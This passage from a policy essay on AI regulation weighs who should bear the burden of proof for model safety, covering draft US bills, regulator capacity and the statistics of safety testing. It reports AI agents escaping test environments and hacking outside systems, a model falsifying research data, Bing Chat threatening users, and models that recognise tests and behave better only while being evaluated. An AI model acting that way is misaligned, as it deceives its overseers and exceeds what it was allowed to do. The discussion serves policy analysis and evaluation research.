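The outsider's costs also depend on what the developer shares. The outsider might spend much of the $20 million working around the lack of weights, logs and help from staff. If the law required the company to provide them, an outsider might be able to run the test for $2 million, which is more than the developer would spend on the same test but less than the $3 million for the developer's test and a check. The developer's advantage would then be a stronger reason to give outside testers access and charge the company than to let the company do the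 testing.

### Why a company may prefer not to know

A developer can have the best access to the evidence and still avoid collecting it. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, found this problem among American chemical manufacturers. People who blame a chemical for their cancer have to produce research showing that it can cause the disease. The manufacturer is usually best placed to do that research, but it will generally escape liability if it does none. If it does the research and finds a danger, it gives the victims' lawyers the evidence they need. Wagner reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80 per cent of the chemicals in commerce.

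A duty to disclose produced little information about long-term effects. Manufacturers of new chemicals had to notify the government and include the results of any safety tests they had, but only about 17 per cent of the notices contained any information about such effects. The government did some testing itself, but by 1987 it had tested only 308 of the 594 substances that its agencies had nominated for cancer studies. In a later article, Wagner (2004) added that when the stakes are high, companies pay to discredit public research that suggests they are doing harm.

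Disclosure laws for AI could reward ignorance in the same way. Under California's SB 53, the company in the earlier example would have no alarming results to report about the fifteen kinds of misuse it had not tested. Unless it had committed to those tests in its own safety framework, it would have little reason to run them.

The comparison with chemicals has limits. Wagner's argument is about harms that appear years later and could have many causes, and she accepts that it may not apply to immediate harms. When an AI agent breaks into a company's servers, investigators can often trace the break-in. Developers also have to measure many of their models' abilities to sell them. But they have more reason to stay ignorant about misuse that nobody could trace to them, or about slow harms such as users' growing dependence on a chatbot.

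One remedy is to penalise the failure to test. Lin (2010), in *Deciphering the Chemical Soup*, proposed that courts treat this failure itself as a public nuisance, so that nobody would have to prove a physical injury. Putting the burden of proof on AI developers would have a similar effect, because they could not release a model without testing it.

Putting the burden of proof on the developer might also make careful behaviour slightly less rewarding. *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens* (Sanchirico, 2008) finds that when a dispute is about how one party behaved, that party has the strongest incentive to behave well if the other party bears the burden. Suppose a careless developer would lose a $50 million lawsuit. If the victims have to prove carelessness, a careful developer pays nothing and is $50 million better off than a careless one. If the developer has to spend $1 million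 proving its care, the advantage falls to $49 million.

That is a small loss if the evidence is cheap. But if victims can't obtain the evidence at all, giving them the burden of proof removes the incentive to take care, because developers win whether or not they were careful.

### The case for leaving decisions to the developer

People can accept that the developer knows best and conclude that officials should stay out of its decisions. Shavell argues that a regulator who understands the risks less well than the company will set the wrong rules. For example, an agency that worried mainly about biological weapons might make every developer spend $100 million on blocking dangerous biology questions, even if the engineers at one company knew that their model's real weakness was a tendency to break out of its test environment. If that company expected to pay for any harm it caused, it would spend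 the money on better barriers.

Advocates can reply that a duty to produce evidence uses the developer's knowledge too. The regulator would set an acceptable level of risk, and the developer would choose its own precautions, such as filters or barriers, and show that they were enough.

Hay and Spier give an example of how a burden of proof can reveal private knowledge. Suppose an undisputed videotape shows whether a defendant was careless, and the court knows that he could present it. If he has the burden of proof and doesn't show the tape, the court can infer that it shows him at fault, however strict the standard of proof is. A regulator could draw a similar inference if it knew that a developer could run a decisive test for $1 million and the developer offered no result.

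The inference is much weaker when the developer can choose what to show. Hay and Spier assume that the court sees all the evidence, perhaps because an opponent will supply anything that one side leaves out. An outsider without the logs can't supply what the developer leaves out. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30 per cent chance of passing any one version of a safety test. If the developer runs eight versions and the results are independent, it has a 94 per cent chance of getting at least one pass to show the regulator.

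The regulator could prevent this by fixing the tests in advance and requiring the developer to report every result, including those from tests it abandoned. The regulator would then need to know which tests mattered and recognise a weak answer. This takes less knowledge than deciding which precautions suit each company, but still a lot, so the reply only partly answers Shavell's objection.

One weakness in Shavell's objection is that liability makes use of a company's knowledge only if the company has acquired it, and the chemical manufacturers Wagner describes had good reason not to. Wagner criticises another of Shavell's articles, on how liability encourages companies to learn about risks, for assuming that victims can get the evidence they need elsewhere. Shavell's point about knowledge is a strong argument against detailed safety rules written by officials, but a much weaker one against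 making the developer show its evidence.

### When the best-informed party has the most to gain

A developer that tests its own model may be choosing between a launch worth billions of dollars and a long delay. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that companies will be selective about what they disclose. Their example is Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that threatened some users in early 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, which other developers could have learned from.

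Employees may also avoid finding things out. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research describing a "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima accident. Safety problems continued even though the companies followed the formal procedures. An AI developer could likewise complete every test on a regulator's list while its staff avoided the questions most likely to delay the launch.

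Developers do publish some unwelcome results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that the UK's AI Security Institute found. A company may find it harder to leave out a problem that a government body already knows about. Nobody outside the companies can count the results they leave out, so neither Microsoft's silence nor these disclosures show how common selective reporting is.

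Outside evaluators also have a conflict of interest if they depend on the companies. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, gets access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. According to Hatheway, it also gets computing credits from the companies it works with. She doesn't accuse METR of softening its findings, and she wants more organisations like it. But a company could stop cooperating with an evaluator whose reports it disliked, and she says developers often deny full access to groups they have no relationship with. Even the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 would be there at the companies' invitation.

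A law could give evaluators a right of access and pay them from a fund that every developer contributes to. If the regulator also chose which evaluator tested each model, a company could not reward a favourable report with more work.

### Whether the government could check the evidence

The obvious body to check developers' evidence in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the government recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what a model can really do. But companies take part voluntarily, and Transformer notes that neither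 they nor other federal agencies have to act on CAISI's advice.

CAISI also has very little money. Its regular budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer reports that CAISI's funding this year is about $15 million, including a temporary loan, and that the British institute has more than three times as many staff.

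IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people if CAISI spent nothing on computing power or outside contractors. The $20 million test in the earlier example would cost more than CAISI's annual budget.

More money could fix part of this. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. FedScoop reported that Representative Jay Obernolte proposed raising its funding to $100 million but withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need.

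Money would not make CAISI independent. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director after four days, and his successor resigned within months. ABC News reported in November that CAISI still had no permanent leader. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring CAISI more influence and money, while others fear it will let politics affect CAISI's findings.

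The public can't easily tell which is happening, because CAISI stopped publishing its assessments of models in June. In a letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the administration to let CAISI resume publishing them where possible. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that in September the White House had still not released the voluntary testing framework it finished in August.

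When an agency is weak, it is more important that developers produce the evidence, because the government can't afford to. But requiring developers to persuade the agency is less useful, because staff who can't judge a safety case will tend either to approve whatever a developer submits or to refuse everything.

### Producing evidence and persuading the regulator

Hay and Spier use "burden of proof" to mean only the burden of production. They treat the burden of persuasion as part of the standard of proof, and show that the two choices are logically independent. A developer can run a test for a twentieth of the price, which is a good reason to make it run the test, report every result and let outsiders check. But the lower price doesn't determine what a regulator should do if the results are ambiguous.

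The argument does support a limited duty to persuade. Wagner distinguishes uncertainty that remains because nobody has paid for the research from uncertainty that no available experiment could settle. Suppose ten of the fifteen untested routes to misuse could be tested for $1 million each, and nobody knows how to test the other five. If the developer skips the ten tests, the regulator can fairly count those gaps against the developer and refuse approval until the results are in, because otherwise the developer would gain by staying ignorant.

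The developer may know almost as little as the regulator about the five routes that nobody can test, so the knowledge argument gives no reason to make it carry the burden of proof on them. An advocate who wants the developer to carry the burden there too needs a different argument, such as the size of the possible harm.

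## Whether a regulator can prove danger before harm occurs

A government that carries the burden of proof has to find evidence that a model is dangerous before the model hurts anyone. If it may act only on evidence of harm, and can't get that evidence until the harm has happened, it is in a proof-of-harm trap. Advocates of moving the burden to developers think regulators will often be in this position.

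### How the trap works

If a law lets a regulator stop a model only when it can show that the model is dangerous, the evidence has to come from tests or from injuries. Outsiders struggle to run good tests because the developer holds the weights, the usage logs and much of the computing power. Injuries would be convincing evidence, but they would come too late for the regulator to prevent them, which is its job.

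The developer could run the tests itself, but a bad result would give the regulator the evidence it needs, so the company may gain by not testing, as Wagner found with chemical manufacturers. It also has a reason not to write down what it already suspects. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide warning that an engineer's email about a possible fault could later help persuade a jury. They cite Grimshaw v. Ford, a California case about a fire in a Ford Pinto, as an example of a company's internal discussion of a risk counting against it.

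When a model has no bad test results on file, people may conclude that it is safe, even if nobody has tested it. Suppose that 10 per cent of models of a certain kind are dangerous, and that a test catches half of the dangerous ones and never flags a safe one. A model that passes the test has about a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, while an untested model still has a 10 per cent chance. A regulator that must prove danger has to allow both to be sold.

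Even thorough, honest testing can leave the regulator with no evidence of danger. If a model does something disastrous once in 10,000 tasks, a test of a thousand tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. If customers gave the model a million tasks a day, the disaster would happen about a hundred times a day.

A legislature could make it easier for a regulator to prove danger before harm occurs without moving the burden of persuasion. It could give the regulator access to the model, and it could require the developer to test it. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would provide access. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and could not deploy a model without complying. The regulator would still need enough skilled staff to use what it received.

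### The argument over evidence-based policy

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of very expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected in an open letter that there was little scientific evidence of such harm from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, writing that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but complained that the bill singled out large models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

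Others made similar arguments that year. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understood what risks AI adds to those of older computer systems. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, most of them academics, took a more limited position. It called for a high standard of evidence for the risks behind any "highly committal policy", which leaves room for less committal measures based on weaker evidence.

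This caution is reasonable because an early law can be burdensome and still miss the real danger. Amodei gave the same reason for supporting mainly disclosure rules until 2026.

Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard of evidence can prevent governments from collecting evidence. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific understanding may be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules at once, because those rules help people understand the risks. Their fifteen proposals include registering frontier models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders assess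 risks.

California's SB 1047 illustrates the argument that regulators can struggle to prove danger before harm occurs. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill partly for lack of evidence, although the audits and incident reports it required would have produced some.

Their argument gives less support to requiring developers to prove safety. A rule that keeps a model off the market until its developer proves it safe limits what the developer can do, so by their definitions it is at least partly substantive. By their account, thin evidence could be a legitimate reason to delay such a rule. They most strongly defend a duty to produce evidence.

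They also compare the calls for evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They print three quotations without attribution and invite readers to guess who said them. One is from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". Another is from Lofgren's letter about SB 1047, and the third is from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer, who opposed action on climate change. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

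The evidence behind the quotations differed, even though they sound alike. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, so the industry was casting doubt on a strong finding. In 2024 nobody had comparable evidence that an AI model would cause mass casualties. The tobacco case shows that companies can keep asking for more proof however much they get. But it is a poor guide to how a regulator could have acted in time, because much of the proof came from studying smokers who had already died.

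Casper and colleagues also allege that five of the Bommasani article's seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to companies that AI regulation might affect. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded companies such as Databricks and World Labs. In October 2024 the article gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Readers deserved to know about these ties, which are a reason to check the argument carefully but don't show that it is wrong.

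The two sides have since moved closer. After the veto, Newsom assembled a working group of academics and industry experts, which, according to Anthropic, endorsed a "trust but verify" approach. Fei-Fei Li, one of the five authors with company ties, helped lead the group, and Bommasani was one of its main writers. Its June 2025 report counted forecasts, simulations and adversarial tests as evidence, along with harm already observed. That summer, Bommasani and many of the same co-authors argued in *Science* that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it, which is close to what Casper and colleagues had asked for.

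California then passed SB 53, which imposes mostly process rules. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

### One model under Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act, which Politico published in October 2026, shows how hard it might be for a government to carry the burden of proof. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed "a foreseeable, imminent risk" of a disaster that killed or seriously hurt over 50 people or caused more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that these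 limits exclude AI-powered fraud and any danger to only a few people.

Suppose a company plans to release a model next week. An outside evaluator has tested it on a replica of a city water company's network, and in three of forty trials it took control of the pumps. The evaluator thinks a criminal could use the model to attack a real network and seriously injure several hundred people.

Before this point, the developer must test the model for serious risks and publish a safety plan and a report on the model. These duties are only burdens of production.

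The evaluator must then decide whether its finding amounts to an imminent risk of one of the listed kinds. If it does, the evaluator must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing its assessment, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. An evaluator that spent another month on the water network would therefore not yet have to report.

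The developer may pay the evaluator, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the draft sets no licensing requirements for evaluators, so they could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, expects them to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The developer in the example might have hired a firm that never built a replica of a water network.

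If the report reaches Commerce, the department has to make its own detailed case to a judge, separate from anything the evaluator has found. With only a week before the release, its staff may have to rerun the trials or find experts on water systems. No other federal department or official could suspend the model while they worked.

The Commerce Department would then petition the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not also require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

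The developer's lawyers could argue that the model did nothing dangerous in 37 of the 40 trials, that a real water company has staff who would notice an attack, and that nobody knows of a criminal who is planning one. A party that asks a court for an order normally has to prove its case, so a judge who couldn't decide between the two accounts would refuse the petition.

| Stage | What someone must show | Who must show it | Result in a doubtful case |
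|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and publication | That it has tested the model and published its plans and results | Developer | The developer can still release the model |
| Evaluator's assessment | An imminent risk of a listed kind | Evaluator | No duty to send a 72-hour report |
| Commerce's review | A foreseeable, imminent risk above the threshold, in a case of its own | Commerce | No petition |
| Federal court | The same risk, to a judge who also weighs the harm of an order | Commerce | No order against the model |

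The threshold sets how large the harm must be but not how likely. A 5 per cent chance of $20 billion in damage has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $1 billion. One judge might call that a foreseeable risk of more than $1 billion, while another might think that harm with a 95 per cent chance of not happening isn't imminent. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the draft's thresholds mirror those in California's AI laws. But California's SB 53 uses them mainly to define which risks a company must assess and report, and a high threshold does more damage when it limits the power to stop a model.

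Each extra decision is also another chance to miss a dangerous model. If the evaluator, the department and the judge each recognised a dangerous model 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes were independent, they would stop only about half of the dangerous models. The same arrangement protects safe models well, because if each wrongly condemned a safe model 10 per cent of the time, the court would block only one safe model in a thousand.

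That protection may be what Anthropic wanted. In June the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, published on thezvi, quotes Bullock calling the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, especially in its emergency powers. He adds that even people who take safety seriously might want weaker powers if they didn't trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. He thinks the draft gives auditors better access to information than the FRONTIER Act would.

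Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied to the critics in a statement that thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He wrote that the aim was to let Commerce, backed by an independent evaluator's assessment, ask a court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. Those two conditions sound easier to prove than an imminent disaster, since the water network trials would be direct evidence of both. Cimino also promised to revise the wording on state laws. On 5 November, Baker Botts still described the bill as an early, private draft.

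### What the rival bills would change

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an order before holding a hearing. The developer could then request a fast administrative hearing, where the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A company that ignored an order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day.

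Both bills put the burden of proof on the government, but they differ on who bears the harm of a delay. If the dispute over the water network took six weeks, the public would normally face the risk for that time under Anthropic's draft, while under the FRONTIER Act the company would normally lose six weeks of sales. A legislature can therefore protect the public from delay without making the developer prove safety. It can let officials stop the model for a short time on limited evidence and require them to prove their case soon afterward.

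The Senate draft that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating in September might have gone further. Stan reported that if the government blocked a company's model, the company could challenge the decision in federal court. American courts usually uphold an agency's decision unless the challenger shows that it was unreasonable or unlawful. If they reviewed these decisions the same way, the company would in practice carry much of the burden of proof once the government had acted. But by mid-September the senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the tests.

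Two Democrats and a Republican in the House released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. According to the announcement, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would include safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". States could adopt stronger rules. One sponsor, Celeste Maloy, said that companies should "be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. A company could do so without proving that its model is safe. The announcement does not say who would have to prove a danger in an emergency, and the sponsors were still taking advice on the bill's text.

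The AI Kill Switch Act deals with this problem more directly by allowing action after a near miss. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the Department of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order if an AI system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its abilities from monitors or gained unauthorised access to its own weights, even if nobody was hurt. It could also act if a model's unintended conduct caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in losses.

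But the department would first have to determine that one of these incidents had occurred. In the water network example, the evaluator has learned what a criminal could do with a model that follows instructions, but no criminal has yet tried. The Kill Switch Act would be more useful against a model that malfunctioned by acting against instructions than against one that did what a dangerous customer asked.

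### Evidence that needs no victims

Regulators in other fields often act before harm has been documented. Aviation authorities investigate near collisions, and drug regulators reject medicines that poison laboratory animals. In 1974 two chemists predicted that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. The United States banned most spray-can uses in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica.

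Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway on how predictions of damage to the ozone layer led people to check for it. Those predictions rested on chemical reactions that other scientists could test in a laboratory. Nobody has an equally reliable theory of how training will affect an AI model's behaviour, so forecasts of an AI disaster deserve less confidence, but a regulator can still use them to decide which tests to demand.

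Laboratory tests work best for misuse that testers can imitate. Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities changed the policy debate without a mass-casualty attack. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift after Anthropic announced the model in April, most visibly among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing AI's risks to national security.

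Near misses are most informative when the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face in July, people learned that the barriers around the agents could fail and that the agents would attack an outside company. A regulator could reasonably demand better barriers on that evidence alone, but would find it harder to prove that the next escape was about to do $1 billion of damage.

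An engineered pandemic might come without any near misses, leaving a regulator with only laboratory tests as evidence. Slower social harms are hard to measure. Casper and colleagues observe that developers can fairly easily train a language model to stop making openly hostile statements about a group, but the model may still associate the group with negative ideas. A regulator that tested only for hostile statements would think the problem had gone away.

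Proving danger before harm occurs is therefore a serious problem when failures are rare, harms develop slowly or attackers make no trial run. The problem is much smaller when a laboratory can reproduce the danger or small failures tend to come before large ones.

### What officials did with the evidence of 2026

By the autumn of 2026, leading developers had disclosed a series of incidents in which AI agents hacked or probed other organisations' systems, so the government had plenty of evidence that did not depend on mass casualties. Baker Botts noted that none of the reported incidents had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Anthropic's draft would not have required that much harm to occur, because its threshold concerns the risk of harm. But the government would have had to argue each time that a limited break-in showed a disaster was imminent.

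Washington's one binding step was to suspend Anthropic's two models under export controls from 12 to 30 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Officials made the decision after a series of phone calls with the company's executives, according to *Риск за $1 млрд. и животът на 50 души*, a Bulgarian account of Politico's reporting. The episode shows that a government can stop a model before a disaster, and that it need not persuade a judge first if another law gives it the power. It is weak evidence that a regulator can prove danger, because officials never had to prove it in public. Some people in the industry feared that officials could restrict their products on a whim.

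The incidents also led to bills in Congress. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Representative Erin Houchin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, cited a model's escape from its test environment that same week as a reason to pass the Act. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. By early December Congress had passed none of these proposals. The president had ordered voluntary reviews of new models in June and signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies in September.

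Lack of evidence only partly explains this. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". Lawmakers also disagreed about whether a federal law should override state ones, and CNA describes Congress as divided and heavily lobbied. The states had been similarly reluctant. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers laws and bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

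Advocates can use this record to argue that developers should have to prove safety. When the government must prove danger, a model stays on sale while officials hesitate, even if they already have good evidence against it. If the developer had to prove safety to a regulator, the model would stay off the market during that delay. This would protect the public when the government is timid or distracted, but it would also let such a government hold back a safe model by doing nothing.

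## Whether opaque models should get no presumption of safety

Advocates argue that a regulator has no grounds for presuming that an untested AI model is safe, because nobody can work out from a trained model's parts what it will do. Most people would step into a newly built lift without asking to see its test results, but engineers chose every part of the lift for a purpose and can predict from them how the whole machine will behave.

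### A machine without a blueprint

If each of a lift's five cables can hold a full car alone, an engineer knows, without cutting one, that the car won't fall if a cable snaps.

A developer builds a language model differently. It starts with billions of numbers and runs a program that changes them slightly, over and over, until the model predicts text well. Later rounds of training reward the answers that people or other programs rate highly. None of the numbers is an instruction to refuse questions about nerve agents, so the developer finds out whether the model refuses them by asking it some.

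According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power base their safety arguments on a precise specification, components that respond the same way to the same inputs, and methods for listing hazards in advance. Trained models lack nearly all of this. Developers discover a model's abilities after training it, and its behaviour can change with the wording of a request or with further training. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may get no notice when the supplier alters it.

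Developers do write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, and trains its models on many examples of how to apply it. But unlike a lift's drawings, which describe the lift itself, the Model Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI is aiming for. Wasil and colleagues cite an international risk management standard under which poor understanding of part of a system is a source of risk.

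Opacity is a reason to demand proof of safety only when a model could do great harm. A trained spelling checker is opaque too, and nobody wants to license one. Even in dangerous models, opacity affects some safety claims more than others. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the claim that a model can't cause a catastrophe from the claim that it could but won't. Testers can support the first claim without understanding the model, by training it for the necessary tasks and showing that it still fails. To support the second, they have to predict its behaviour in situations they haven't tested, which is where knowing how the model works would help most.

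Clymer and colleagues expect that as models become more capable, developers will rely more on the claim that a model won't cause harm. That has begun to happen with hacking. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model, released in September, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Its safety therefore depends on how it behaves and on the controls around it.

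### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of cases, and testers run n independent trials. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually look for the value of p at which a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When a model passes n trials without a failure and n is large, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 clean trials, that limit is 1 per cent. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, they need about 300,000 clean trials.

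Even a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 tasks may be far too high. Testers would need more than a billion trials without a failure to show that a model handling a million tasks a day would fail less than once a year on average.

Astra's tests were large but fell well short of this. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks its staff had given Codex, its programming tool, and simulated what Astra would have done next in each. An automated monitor found no case in which the model's behaviour was part of a wider plan to act against its instructions. This puts the rate below about 1 in 18,000 if the monitor catches every case, and below about 1 in 9,000 if it catches half. OpenAI warns that its staff's tasks differ from its customers'.

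The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use, and small changes in a task can have a large effect. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. The model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, but in none of 20,000 when the prompt explained the harm that bad data would do. The runs with the explanation imply a failure rate below 1 in 6,700 for such prompts, but the rate without it was about 1 in 590.

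The UK AI Security Institute found a similar contrast in simulated hacking exercises. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. A regulator who had seen only the runs with the stricter wording would have had a much better opinion of the model.

Users may also collectively put far more effort than the testers into getting around a model's safeguards, as Clymer and colleagues note. OpenAI accepts that its tests can't cover everything. It said it wanted models to behave as intended "across far more situations than we can ever test", in a post reproduced in РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*.

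Testers can learn more from each trial by making it harder than ordinary use. If a stress test provoked failures a hundred times as often, 3,000 trials without a failure would be as informative as 300,000 ordinary ones. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company built a test of this kind, with very difficult hacking problems and a tempting, unauthorised shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, tried to use the shortcut in 55.4 per cent of runs, and Astra in none. That is good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol in this situation. But nobody knows how many ordinary tasks one such run is equivalent to, and OpenAI says the result does not show that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

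### How much a pass should reassure a regulator

In the earlier example, 10 per cent of the models were dangerous and the test never flagged a safe one. If the test caught 80 per cent of the dangerous models instead of half, it would pass 20 dangerous models and 900 safe ones out of every 1,000 tested, so a model that passed would have about a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous.

Now suppose that many of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well until it is over, so that the test catches only 20 per cent of all dangerous models. Eighty dangerous models will then pass, and a model that passes will have about an 8 per cent chance of being dangerous. The regulator's estimate before the test was 10 per cent, so a pass is very weak evidence of safety.

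More tests help only if they have different weaknesses. If ten independent tests each caught 20 per cent of dangerous models, passing all ten would reduce the chance that a model is dangerous to about 1 per cent. If a model could recognise all ten tests from the same clue, passing ten would be no more reassuring than passing one.

If approving a dangerous model would do 100 times as much harm as approving a safe one would do good, as in an earlier example, the regulator should approve a model only when the chance that it is dangerous is below about 1 per cent. If that chance were 10 per cent before testing, the regulator would need a test that caught more than 91 per cent of dangerous models.

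The estimated chance that a model is dangerous before it is tested matters as much as the test result. Opacity doesn't provide that estimate, because not knowing how a model works is as much a reason to doubt that it is dangerous as to doubt that it is safe. If only one new model in 10,000 were dangerous, the regulator could approve an untested one under the same rule. An opponent can point out that hundreds of opaque models have gone on sale without a catastrophe. An advocate can reply that those models lacked the new one's abilities, so their record is a poor guide. This reply is persuasive for a model with a new dangerous ability, but much less so for a minor update.

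### Models that recognise a test

The fall from 80 to 20 per cent in the example was invented, but evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is real and growing. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested whether twelve models could tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big American companies did better than its predecessors. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models rose from almost no evaluation awareness to near American levels within months.

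In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo published evidence that recognising a test can change how a model behaves. After they trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also remarked more often that it might be in a test. Covert actions became less common when the researchers altered the model's written reasoning to include such remarks, and more common when they altered it to exclude them. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the model thought it was being tested.

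By 2026 testers were treating signs that a model knew it was being tested as a reason to distrust their own results. Apollo had three days to examine Astra, and found that the model mentioned being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at one setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about whether the model was well behaved. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess another frontier model because the model mentioned testing so often.

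*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a blog post, describes a quick experiment that added a line telling the model its task was part of a benchmark. The line cut the share of runs in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut from 34 to 7 per cent. It barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose share fell from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment used a single test environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

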